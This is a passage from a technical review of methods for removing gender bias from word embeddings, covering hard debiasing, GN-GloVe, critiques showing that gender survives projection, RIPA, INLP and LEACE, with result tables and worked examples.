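Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore needed other tests, and their main one was to generate analogies again. Hard debiasing reduced the stereotyped share of the top 150 pairs from 19 to 6 percent, counting a pair as stereotyped if at least six raters judged it so. With a cut-off of five raters, the number of stereotyped pairs fell from 38 to 13, so the improvement doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. The number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The debiased embedding completed the standard analogy question "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "physician" instead of "nurse".

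This result is less impressive than it looks, because the formula for generating analogies gives higher scores to pairs whose difference is more nearly parallel to she − he. After equalising, she − he lies entirely along g, while the difference between two neutralised words has no component along g. A pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon" therefore scores zero and can't appear on the new list, however much gender information the two vectors still contain.

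Every pair on the new list has to include a word that kept its gender. Each of the 13 stereotyped pairs, which include hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer, diva–superstar and maid–housekeeper, contains at least one of the 218 words that the researchers had exempted by hand. The experiment confirms that the algorithm does what its formulas require, but it does not test whether gender survives elsewhere in the vectors.

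The researchers also checked that the embedding remained useful. Two standard benchmarks compare the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of the same word pairs, and a third consists of analogy questions:

| Benchmark | Original | Hard-debiased | Soft-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies (MSR) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

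The scores hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the method alters most word vectors only slightly. A neutral word whose cosine with g is 0.08 loses only 0.08², or about 0.6 percent, of its squared length.

The researchers tested indirect bias only by repeating the "softball" and "football" example. After debiasing, "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations furthest towards "softball". "Infielder", "major leaguer" and "investigator" replaced them, while "bookkeeper" only moved from second place to fourth. The change is encouraging, but the test covered just one pair of sports, which the researchers chose themselves.

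Later evidence raises doubts about the equalising step. Vargas and Cotterell compared the full 2016 method with a version that neutralises every word and equalises none. They measured bias with WEAT, where zero means no association and a negative score means a reversed stereotype. On the maths and arts test, the original Google News vectors scored 1.00. Neutralising every word brought the score to −0.54, while the full method brought it to −1.17, further from zero than the original. They concluded that equalising brings no improvement over neutralising everything, although the simpler version also removes gender from words that should keep it.

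### GN-GloVe: confining gender to one coordinate

Hard debiasing alters an embedding after training. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues instead changed the training itself. They wanted to avoid relying on a separate classifier whose mistakes carry over into the vectors, and to keep gender information available for fields such as medicine and social science, where it can be essential.

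Their method, GN-GloVe (Gender-Neutral GloVe), reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender. All the other coordinates, which they write as w⁽ᵃ⁾, should be free of it. Training minimises

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

- J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to the co-occurrence counts.
- J_D pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition towards opposite ends of the reserved coordinate. In the main version, it is minus the absolute difference between the sum of that coordinate over the male words and its sum over the female words.
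- J_E adds up (v·w⁽ᵃ⁾)² over the neutral words, where v is the average difference between male and female words in the other coordinates. This penalises neutral words for any overlap with a gender direction there. The program re-estimates v at the start of each pass through the data.

The reserved coordinate doesn't distinguish definitions from stereotypes. "Waiter" and "waitress" end up far apart on it, but "doctor" and "housekeeper" also lean opposite ways. A user who wants neither association can delete the coordinate. Like hard debiasing, J_E also depends on a single gender direction, so it doesn't penalise gender information that direction doesn't capture.

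Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on English Wikipedia and applied hard debiasing to a copy of the GloVe vectors. The average size of occupation words' projections onto the he–she direction was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for hard-debiased GloVe. By this measure, hard debiasing removed more gender information than GN-GloVe did.

GN-GloVe did better at telling definitions from stereotypes. In a test called SemBias, a program has to choose which of four word pairs is most like "he" and "she". One pair is gendered by definition, such as waiter–waitress, one is a stereotype, such as doctor–nurse, and two have nothing to do with gender. These are the percentages of questions on which each embedding led to the definitional or the stereotyped pair:

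| Embedding | Definitional, all 440 questions | Stereotyped, all 440 questions | Definitional, 40 questions with new pairs | Stereotyped, 40 questions with new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 | 57.5 | 20 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 84.1 | 6.4 | 25 | 27.5 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 | 75 | 15 |

GN-GloVe's 97.7 percent is inflated because its training used 20 of the 22 definitional pairs in the test. The 40 questions built on the other two pairs are a fairer comparison. GN-GloVe still came first on these, while hard-debiased GloVe did no better than guessing among four options. This may be because hard debiasing treated some of these gendered words as neutral. But with only two new pairs, the result could easily be due to the particular words involved.

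On general benchmarks, GN-GloVe was slightly better than GloVe at most word similarity tests and slightly worse at analogies, scoring 68.9 against GloVe's 70.8 on the larger analogy set. Its main practical drawback is that it requires training a new embedding, whereas hard debiasing works on existing vectors. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) points out that this training can be difficult and expensive for a large corpus.

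### Two genders, one direction and a list of exceptions

Both methods start from pairs of male and female words, so they treat gender as binary. This was normal in the field and remained so. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, cite a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language technology, over 93 percent of which treated gender as binary. They also object to what the 2016 study counted as appropriate. Raters accepted "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" as a she–he pair, and both terms are among the 218 words that keep their gender. Hafner and colleagues argue that this confuses pronouns with anatomy and implies that a person with ovaries can't be "he".

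Adding more words to the defining pairs would not solve the problem. The formulas allow sets of more than two words, and *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) extends neutralising and equalising to biases that involve several groups. But this needs meaningful vectors for every group. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, counted about 15 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia, but only 4,500 of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze", two pronouns that some non-binary people use. Most uses of "xe" and "ze" were not pronouns, since "Xe" is also an organisation and "ze" a Polish word. In GloVe vectors trained on this text, the nearest neighbours of "xe" included "xa" and "gtx", so a gender direction computed from such vectors would be mostly noise.

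Some evidence supports the assumption of a single direction. Vargas and Cotterell tried several non-linear versions of the method, which remove curved patterns as well as flat ones, and none did noticeably better than the original. This suggests that a flat subspace captures much of the bias, though they note that another non-linear method might still work better. Their result also doesn't establish that one dimension is enough.

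Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, analyzed projection for an embedding that perfectly reproduces the co-occurrence statistics of its corpus. They proved that, under some further technical conditions, projecting out the differences between chosen word pairs is equivalent to training on a corpus in which every other word is equally associated with both members of each pair. The 2016 method does not meet the requirements. It first rescales all vectors to length 1, which discards information, and it removes only the first principal component, whereas the proof requires removing every dimension that the differences span, which could be ten dimensions for ten pairs.

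Even a method that met the requirements would make words neutral only with respect to the chosen pairs. If the vector from "policeman" to "policewoman" differs from the vector from "man" to "woman", removing the man–woman difference doesn't make a word neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why researchers could still group debiased words by gender in later tests.

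Kresin and colleagues removed up to k principal components from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, another static embedding. Direct bias was close to zero after they removed the first component, while WEAT scores changed slowly and sometimes rose again. Removing each additional component moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words tended to keep fewer of their original neighbours.

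The list of exceptions determines which associations count as legitimate, and people can reasonably disagree about what belongs on it. *OSCaR* (2020) warns that projection may weaken the link between "pregnant" and words like "female" and "mother". A program could need that link to work out whom a sentence refers to. "Pregnant" is not among the 218 seed words, so it would keep its association with women only if the classifier added it to the list.

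The list is also specific to English. In languages with grammatical gender, most nouns carry a gender marker, and Bolukbasi and colleagues left these languages to future work. Zhao and colleagues say GN-GloVe can work in any language, given a list of its gendered words. The literature review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) calls it unclear whether either method can be extended to languages with grammatical gender. A rule that exempts gendered words could exempt most of the nouns in such a language, because even words like "table" and "chair" can have a grammatical gender.

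## What gender information survives the projection, and why?

Measures based on the gender direction can't detect what hard debiasing leaves behind, so Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender elsewhere in the vectors of the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe. In both, they could still tell most formerly female-leaning words from formerly male-leaning ones. They concluded that the two methods mostly hide bias instead of removing it. In the same year, Ethayarajh and colleagues defended projection with a mathematical proof. The two results use different definitions of an unbiased word, so they conflict less than they seem to.

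### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg kept frequent lower-case words, except those that each method treats as gendered, such as "mother" and "queen". This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They labelled each word by its projection onto the he–she direction in the untreated embedding, which for GN-GloVe meant ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. A "biased" word in their results is therefore one that leaned towards "he" or "she" in that embedding, whether or not people hold a stereotype about it.

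The clustering algorithm k-means sorted the vectors for the 500 most female-leaning and the 500 most male-leaning words into two groups by distance, without access to the gender labels. The groups matched the labels for 999 of the 1,000 words in the untreated Google News vectors, and for 925 after hard debiasing. Random guessing would match about 500.

After debiasing, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also leaned female before. Gonen and Goldberg therefore measured bias through a word's neighbours. They counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had leaned male or female before debiasing, then correlated this with the word's own original lean. They did the same for occupations alone.

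Finally, they trained a non-linear classifier to predict the labels. They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained on a random 1,000 and tested on the other 4,000. The classifier, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, judges a new word by its distance from the training words. These are the results before and after treatment:

| Test | Google News | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
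| Clustering 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifying 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Debiasing increased the classifier's mistakes from about 70 on the original Google News vectors to 445 on the hard-debiased ones. But the classifier was still right almost 90% of the time, so the debiased vectors clearly still contain gender information.

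Clustering recovered less gender information from GN-GloVe than from hard-debiased embeddings, but classification recovered more. K-means tends to split words where they differ most, so a lower clustering score may only mean that gender is no longer the largest difference between them. A classifier trained on labels can also use smaller differences. GN-GloVe also removed less gender information than hard debiasing, as Zhao and colleagues found for occupation words, so the classifier probably still used some information along the ordinary gender direction. The results for hard debiasing are therefore better evidence that gender information also exists outside that direction.

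The clustering and classification tests use the easiest cases. The 5,000 most biased words are about a fifth of the vocabulary for hard debiasing and a tenth for GN-GloVe, and a classifier would presumably do worse on words that were only slightly biased. The correlation covers all words, so it doesn't have this limitation, and it hardly fell after debiasing.

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three gender tests by Caliskan and colleagues, using men's and women's first names because debiasing already deals well with words like "girl" and "brother". All three associations remained statistically significant in both embeddings. For hard debiasing, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for maths and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Gonen and Goldberg didn't report effect sizes, so the p-values don't show how much the associations had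 weakened.

Other researchers soon adopted the tests. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020), for example, uses them as its standard measures of bias in the vectors.

### Why most neighbours stay neighbours

The explanation starts with the inner product. Suppose two neutral words, w and v, have vectors of length 1 and gender components a and b. Their similarity is then

w·v = a × b + (inner product of everything else)

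Projection removes a × b and nothing more. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards slightly enlarges what is left.

For the 327 occupations in the 2016 study, the average gender component was 0.08, ignoring sign. If two words both lean the same way by that amount, the projection lowers their similarity by 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If both have a component of 0.3, which is a strong lean, their similarity drops by 0.09.

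How much this matters depends on how similar the words were. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found that two randomly chosen words in the Google News embedding have an average similarity of 0.13. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker", which are both occupations, have a similarity of 0.50. The following table gives the similarity that remains after projection and rescaling, with the share lost in brackets:

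| Original similarity | Both components 0.08 | Both components 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.497 (0.6%) | 0.451 (10%) |
| 0.13 | 0.124 (4%) | 0.044 (66%) |

A word's nearest neighbours are the words most similar to it, so they belong in the top row. Even two strongly female-leaning neighbours keep 90 percent of their similarity after the projection, and ordinary ones keep nearly all of it. Gonen and Goldberg also observed that most pairs keep their previous similarity, so most words that were grouped together stay together.

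The bottom row shows why the 2016 example of indirect bias looked encouraging. "Receptionist" and "softball" have little in common apart from their association with women, so projection can greatly change their similarity. It can change the similarity of "receptionist" and "nurse" very little, because both words are also associated with offices, patients and appointments.

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, measured how common gender-driven neighbours are. They listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each neutral word in a GloVe embedding, then calculated what share of each similarity was due to the gender direction. That share was above 5 percent for a weighted average of 3.8 percent of neighbours. Hard debiasing cut this already small proportion by more than half, to 1.5 percent.

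*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) found that gender-driven closeness in debiased embeddings persisted more among stereotyped occupations and adjectives than in the vocabulary as a whole. The word "nurse" fits this pattern. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) plots its neighbours in word2vec vectors, which still include "schoolteacher" and "housekeeper" after hard debiasing.

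Small losses can't fully explain why gender information survives in the most biased words, however. If two words have components of magnitude 0.3 along g, removing g lowers their similarity by 0.09 when the components have the same sign and raises it by 0.09 when the signs are opposite. The gap between same-gender and opposite-gender pairs therefore narrows by 0.18 before rescaling, which is more than the average similarity of two random words. If gender had been present only along g, strongly biased words should have become hard to sort by gender. K-means still sorted 92.5 percent of them correctly, so the female-leaning and male-leaning words must also differ systematically in the other 299 dimensions.

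Gender information survives because the shared contexts that make "nurse" lean female also determine the rest of its vector. Removing g erases the component that "nurse" shares with "she", but leaves most of what it shares with "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association, but does not determine it.

### A proof that projection works

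Ethayarajh and colleagues approached the question through the co-occurrence statistics that GloVe and skip-gram fit. These statistics form a large table, in which the entry M(w, x) records how strongly the word w is associated with the word x in the corpus. For skip-gram, the entry is the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than chance would predict, minus a constant. Each entry should equal the inner product of the vector for w and the vector for x as a neighbour, written x_c.

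The researchers call a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as "she" and "he" if its two entries are the same, M(w, she) = M(w, he). The proof that projection achieves this is short:

1. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, then M(w, she) − M(w, he) = w·(she_c − he_c).
2. If the neighbour vectors are just the ordinary word vectors multiplied by some number λ, this equals λ × w·(she − he).
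3. Projecting the direction she − he out of w makes w·(she − he) zero, so the two entries become equal.

The treated vectors are then the ones that would have resulted from a corpus in which w was equally associated with "she" and "he".

Real embeddings satisfy the first two conditions only approximately. A few hundred numbers per word can't exactly reproduce a table with tens of thousands of columns, and the neighbour vectors need not be scaled copies of the others. The 2016 method also departs from the theorem in other ways, so the proof justifies projection in general more than it justifies the particular vectors that Gonen and Goldberg tested.

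Even perfect conditions would not rule out the clusters they found. A small invented example shows why. Let λ be 1, and let the vectors be

she = (1, 1, 0), he = (−1, 1, 0)
nurse = (0.5, 1, 1), surgeon = (−0.5, 1, −1), receptionist = (0.5, 0.5, 1)

The difference between "she" and "he" lies along the first axis, so debiasing sets the first coordinate of the three occupations to zero. These are some of the association scores before and after:

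| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 1.5 | 1 |
| nurse, he | 0.5 | 1 |
| surgeon, she | 0.5 | 1 |
| surgeon, he | 1.5 | 1 |
| nurse, receptionist | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| surgeon, receptionist | −0.75 | −0.5 |

After the projection, "nurse" and "surgeon" are both unbiased in the sense of the theorem, but "nurse" is still strongly associated with "receptionist" and "surgeon" is not. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" was originally biased toward female can therefore guess the original biases of the other two words. In the hypothetical unbiased corpus, nurses are called "he" as often as "she", but they still appear in the same sentences as receptionists.

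The theorem that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's experiments because it concerns the columns of the table that belong to the chosen pairs, while the experiments tested patterns across all the other columns. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the clusters come from gendered pairs outside the chosen set, which may explain some of them. But adding more pairs would not have helped in the example above, because the remaining clue is a word that is neutral by definition.

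### RIPA and the case against the association test

Ethayarajh and colleagues also used their theory to propose a new measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words x and y, it is

RIPA(w) = w·(x − y) / ‖x − y‖

With several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces the single difference. RIPA is nearly the same as the 2016 projection. The main change is that RIPA doesn't rescale w to length 1 first, because a vector's length carries information about the word.

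Its advantage is that it has a meaning in terms of the corpus. If skip-gram vectors reproduced the table exactly, RIPA would equal

log( p(w | x) / p(w | y) ) / (λ ‖x − y‖)

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. Suppose "nurse" made up 0.3 percent of the words near "she" and 0.1 percent of those near "he". The ratio would be 3 and its natural logarithm about 1.1. Dividing this by λ and the distance between "she" and "he" gives the RIPA that the corpus predicts, which researchers can then compare with the actual value in the embedding.

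The association test used by Caliskan and colleagues relies on cosines, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this makes it overestimate bias. A cosine divides the inner product of two vectors by their lengths, and a vector's length depends on how frequent the word is. Suppose "door" has length 5 and an inner product of 2 with both "masculine" and "feminine". It is unbiased by the theorem's definition because the inner products are equal. But if "masculine" has length 4 and "feminine" has length 5, the cosines are 0.10 and 0.08, and "door" appears to lean male. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this effect often goes unnoticed with gender, since pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most corpora. The risk is greater with more loosely matched lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

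They also show how easily the test can be manipulated when each list contains only one word. The effect size is then always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible, however small the difference in similarity. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the comparison words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". This is a problem for short, hand-picked lists, but less so for the original tests, which used longer lists taken from psychology.

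*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) defends measuring bias with cosines, because some programs, such as those that group similar documents, compare cosines directly. It objects instead that the association test can also underestimate bias and that the test's results aren't comparable between embeddings. In Gonen and Goldberg's work, these criticisms affect only the tests with names, because the clustering, neighbour and classifier results don't use the association test.

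RIPA also has weaknesses, including that its results can depend on which word pair defines gender. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would make a negligible difference, because the two pairs have roughly the same difference vector. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on 320 occupations in the Google News embedding, 91 (28 percent) switched from male to female or the reverse. "Surgeon" leans male with the pair "she" and "he", but female with "woman" and "man".

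The neighbour measure was even less stable. Fewer than 15 percent of the occupations kept the same direction across all ten of the 2016 word pairs, compared with about a quarter for RIPA. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) found that the scores seldom depend much on the random numbers used to start training, but that cosine differences, RIPA and the neighbour measure often disagree. Words with scores near zero are probably the main problem, since a small change can reverse their direction. The 1,000 most biased words should be much less sensitive to such changes.

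### How much gender does the embedding add?

RIPA allowed Ethayarajh and colleagues to separate the bias already in the text from the bias that training adds. They trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's actual RIPA with the value its co-occurrences predicted, averaged over the ten pairs from the 2016 study. Negative values in this table mean a female lean:

| Word or group | Predicted from corpus | Actual in embedding |
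|---|---|---|
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 164 words gendered by definition, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 randomly chosen neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

On average, training did not change the association for the random words, which represent most of the vocabulary. It roughly doubled the association for words that are gendered by definition and nearly doubled it for stereotyped ones. The predicted values depend on estimates of two constants in the theory, but an error in these estimates would probably have affected all three groups, so it is unlikely to explain why only two changed.

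The researchers attribute the increase to second-order co-occurrence. Direct co-occurrence with gendered words predicts less than a fifth of the gender lean of "nurse". This fits Gonen and Goldberg's results, because the vector still encodes the shared contexts that strengthened the lean, even after the projection.

Some stereotypes survive simply because the algorithm never touches them. Ethayarajh and colleagues found serious errors in the 2016 classifier's list of exempted words, which included "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but not "godfather". Debiasing is meant to remove stereotyped analogies and keep appropriate ones, but when they applied it with this list to the stronger analogies from the 2016 study, 80 percent of the stereotyped ones still held, compared with only 16.5 percent of the appropriate ones.

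They then replaced the list with a rule. The rule computes one direction from pairs like "man" and "woman" and another from stereotyped pairs like "doctor" and "midwife", and debiases a word only if it lies further along the second direction than the first. With the same projection, 94.9 percent of the appropriate analogies and 36.7 percent of the stereotyped ones survived.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the type of classifier used in 2016 recognised only 59 percent of the gender-specific words in a test set split equally between gender-specific and neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg excluded the exempted words from their clustering and classification tests, so the gender information they recovered is in addition to any left by the classifier's mistakes.

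### Do the clusters amount to bias?

Some of the words that cluster after debiasing are not stereotypes. The most female-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's list for hard debiasing were "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy", and the most male-leaning were "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman". "Breastfeeding" is associated with women for reasons that have little to do with prejudice. "Rookie" and "training camp" are common in sports reports, as are "teammates" and "knee surgery", which were near the bottom of the male list. Sorting these words purely by subject could put sport in one group and clothes and childcare in the other, which would match the gender labels quite well.

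Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that the debiasing may have been incomplete or may have missed gendered pairs outside the chosen set. But they add that the clusters might reflect something other than gender, such as types of occupation that happen to coincide with gender stereotypes. They therefore don't accept the clusters as evidence against cosine-based measures of bias.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They thought that most associations mix gender with other factors in ways that are hard to disentangle. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male in the Google News embedding, but they would be similar even if neither did. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) gives another example: "carpenter" may be closer to "strong" than to "emotional" because carpentry is physical work, rather than because of gender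 stereotypes.

The labels are also only loosely related to what people regard as stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues took 58 trait words, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", that a well-known psychological inventory classes as masculine or feminine. They compared this classification with each word's lean towards "he" or "she", the same pair that Gonen and Goldberg used. Agreement was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

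Subject matter explains the results for occupations less easily, since all the words are jobs and the contrast between sport and childcare matters less. Hard debiasing reduced the correlation more for occupations than for the whole vocabulary, but it was still 0.606. Occupations also differ in subject, though. Nurses and caregivers both look after people, so their vectors ought to be similar. A better test would take words on the same subject that leaned toward opposite genders before debiasing, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and check whether they can still be told apart by gender once their shared medical setting is accounted for. Gonen and Goldberg didn't do this, so their figures don't show how much of the clustering is due to subject matter.

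Their main concern, though, doesn't depend on why the words cluster. They imagine a program that learns to screen CVs, without seeing applicants' gender, from an employer's past decisions, which favoured men. If it learns to mark down a few female-leaning words, it may also mark down others that were absent from its training examples, because their vectors are similar. This would harm an applicant who mentions "softball" even if the word is close to other female-leaning words for an innocent reason. The classifier experiment shows that such generalisation is possible, since 1,000 labelled words were enough to predict the labels of most of the other 4,000.

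The same closeness also makes the vectors useful. A program that matches nurses with vacancies has to treat "nurse" and "caregiver" as related, and a method that separated them to hide their former gender associations would make its matches worse. The clusters are therefore good evidence that debiased vectors contain usable substitutes for gender, but weaker evidence of how much prejudice remains in them. It is also unclear whether a real program would rely on those substitutes, because the CV screener and the search engine in the 2016 study are both hypothetical.

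## Can a stronger method erase what the projection leaves?

Hard debiasing removes one direction, but female-leaning and male-leaning words also differ along others. Later researchers wrote programs to find and remove those too. The best of these methods provably stop linear classifiers from detecting gender. Small neural networks can often still detect it, though, and stronger erasure destroys more of the gender information that programs legitimately need.

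### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which is a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict each word's gender label from its vector.
2. Project the direction that the classifier relies on out of every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

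The invented vectors for "nurse", "surgeon" and "receptionist" show why one round is not enough. Hard debiasing set their first coordinate to zero, which left (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (0, 0.5, 1). A new classifier can still separate "surgeon" from the other two by the third coordinate. INLP removes that coordinate as well, leaving (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0). The vectors for "nurse" and "surgeon" are now identical, so no classifier can distinguish them, but nothing else that uses the vectors can tell the two words apart either. In 300 dimensions, a second projection removes a much smaller share of the information.

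Ravfogel and colleagues took GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They chose the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "she", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "he" and 7,500 that leaned hardly at all. They set aside 30 percent of these words for testing and ran the loop for 35 rounds:

| Test | Before | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, accuracy | 100% | 49.3% |
| Overlap between k-means clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% |
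| Correlation with neighbours' gender, occupations | 0.852 | 0.734 |
| Agreement with people's similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | 0.373 | 0.489 |

The linear classifier performed at chance. The overlap score for the clusters is stricter than the accuracy that Gonen and Goldberg used, but a score of 0.31 percent would correspond to an accuracy of about 53 percent if the two clusters were equally large. INLP therefore passes the clustering test that hard debiasing failed. The results of the three association tests with men's and women's names were also no longer statistically significant.

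The correlation with neighbours fell much less. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may still have mostly male-leaning neighbours simply because it is close to other scientific professions.

The improvement in word similarity is odd, because projection can only remove information. Scores on three other similarity tests also rose, by 0.04 to 0.10. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that many vectors have a large gender component that doesn't affect how people judge similarity, but they didn't test this. Alternatively, INLP may have removed some of the vectors' dominant directions, in which case the gain would have little to do with gender. Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that removing a few such directions improves word vectors on similarity tests, as Wang, Lin and colleagues note in *Double-Hard Debias* (2020).

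### How many directions does gender occupy?

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender information spans dozens to hundreds of directions. A linear classifier was right 54.4 percent of the time after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7 percent of the time when they instead removed the ten differences between the 2016 word pairs. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) concluded nearly the opposite, that there is roughly one important gender direction and further ones look much like random variation.

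Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, showed that INLP's many rounds are mostly unnecessary. Their method, Mean Projection, removes the direction between the average vectors of female-leaning and male-leaning words. This single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on WEAT, but the researchers doubt that INLP removes subtler bias, partly because most of its effects appeared only after linear classifiers had already failed.

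The number of gender directions depends on how one looks for them. Many directions can predict gender, but removing one well-chosen direction, which is not the line from "he" to "she", is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting it.

### LEACE: making the averages equal

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that if female-leaning and male-leaning words have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. This is because a linear classifier gives each word the score w·x + b, so a group's average score is the score of its average vector.

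The proof also has to show that a classifier can't do better by spreading its scores around that average. Standard training methods minimise a convex loss, a penalty whose curve bends upwards. For such a loss, the average penalty over a group is never smaller than the penalty at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). Spreading the scores therefore can't reduce the loss, and the best linear classifier gives every word the same score, whatever its vector.

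The same condition can be written as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Let z be 1 for a female-leaning word and 0 for a male-leaning one. For each coordinate xᵢ,

Cov(xᵢ, z) = (share of female words) × (average xᵢ over female words − average xᵢ over all words)

This is zero for every coordinate exactly when the two groups have the same average vector.

The guarantee covers the loss but not the number of correct answers. In the earlier "one or the other but not both" example, the two classes have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), yet a line that cuts off (0, 0) sorts three of the four points correctly. Ordinary training won't find that line. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that even when two groups have equal averages, some linear score may still rank one above the other more often than chance.

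Many transformations equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W "whitens" the vectors, stretching and rotating them until they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that varies with the label, which for two classes lies along a single direction. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. Everything can be calculated directly from averages and covariances, without a loop.

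Four invented words show how this differs from an ordinary projection. The female words average (1, 0) and the male ones (−1, 0), so the difference lies along the first axis:

| Word | Original | Ordinary projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Female 2 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Male 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Male 2 | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) |

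Both methods give the two groups the same average. Ordinary projection deletes the whole first coordinate, which moves the words by an average squared distance of 5, while LEACE moves them by only 1. In these data, the first coordinate tends to be twice the second. LEACE keeps that part of the first coordinate because it has nothing to do with gender.

LEACE makes the least change in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between old and new vectors, among all transformations that multiply by a matrix, add a constant and bring the covariance to zero. The same solution is best for every measure of length based on an inner product. Because LEACE minimises an average, an individual word can still move a long way. Even a small movement may remove something useful.

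Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's contextual vectors, not on word2vec or GloVe. LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier to chance with a much smaller change to the vectors than INLP needed. In a separate experiment on 18 parts of speech, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds without fully hiding the part-of-speech information, while LEACE removed 17. Researchers have since tried both methods inside translation models.

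### Does a curved version of hard debiasing work better?

All these methods remove flat subspaces, and there is no obvious reason why gender should be flat. Vargas and Cotterell, whose non-linear versions of hard debiasing did no better than the original, built them with kernels, functions that compare vectors as if each had many extra coordinates, such as products of the original ones. A flat cut in that larger space can be a curved one in the original space. They ran the 2016 procedure there, neutralising every word, and repeated two of Gonen and Goldberg's tests:

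| Test | Untreated | Linear version | RBF kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying unseen words, Google News | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Classifying unseen words, GloVe | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 91.4% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender, Google News | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.708 |
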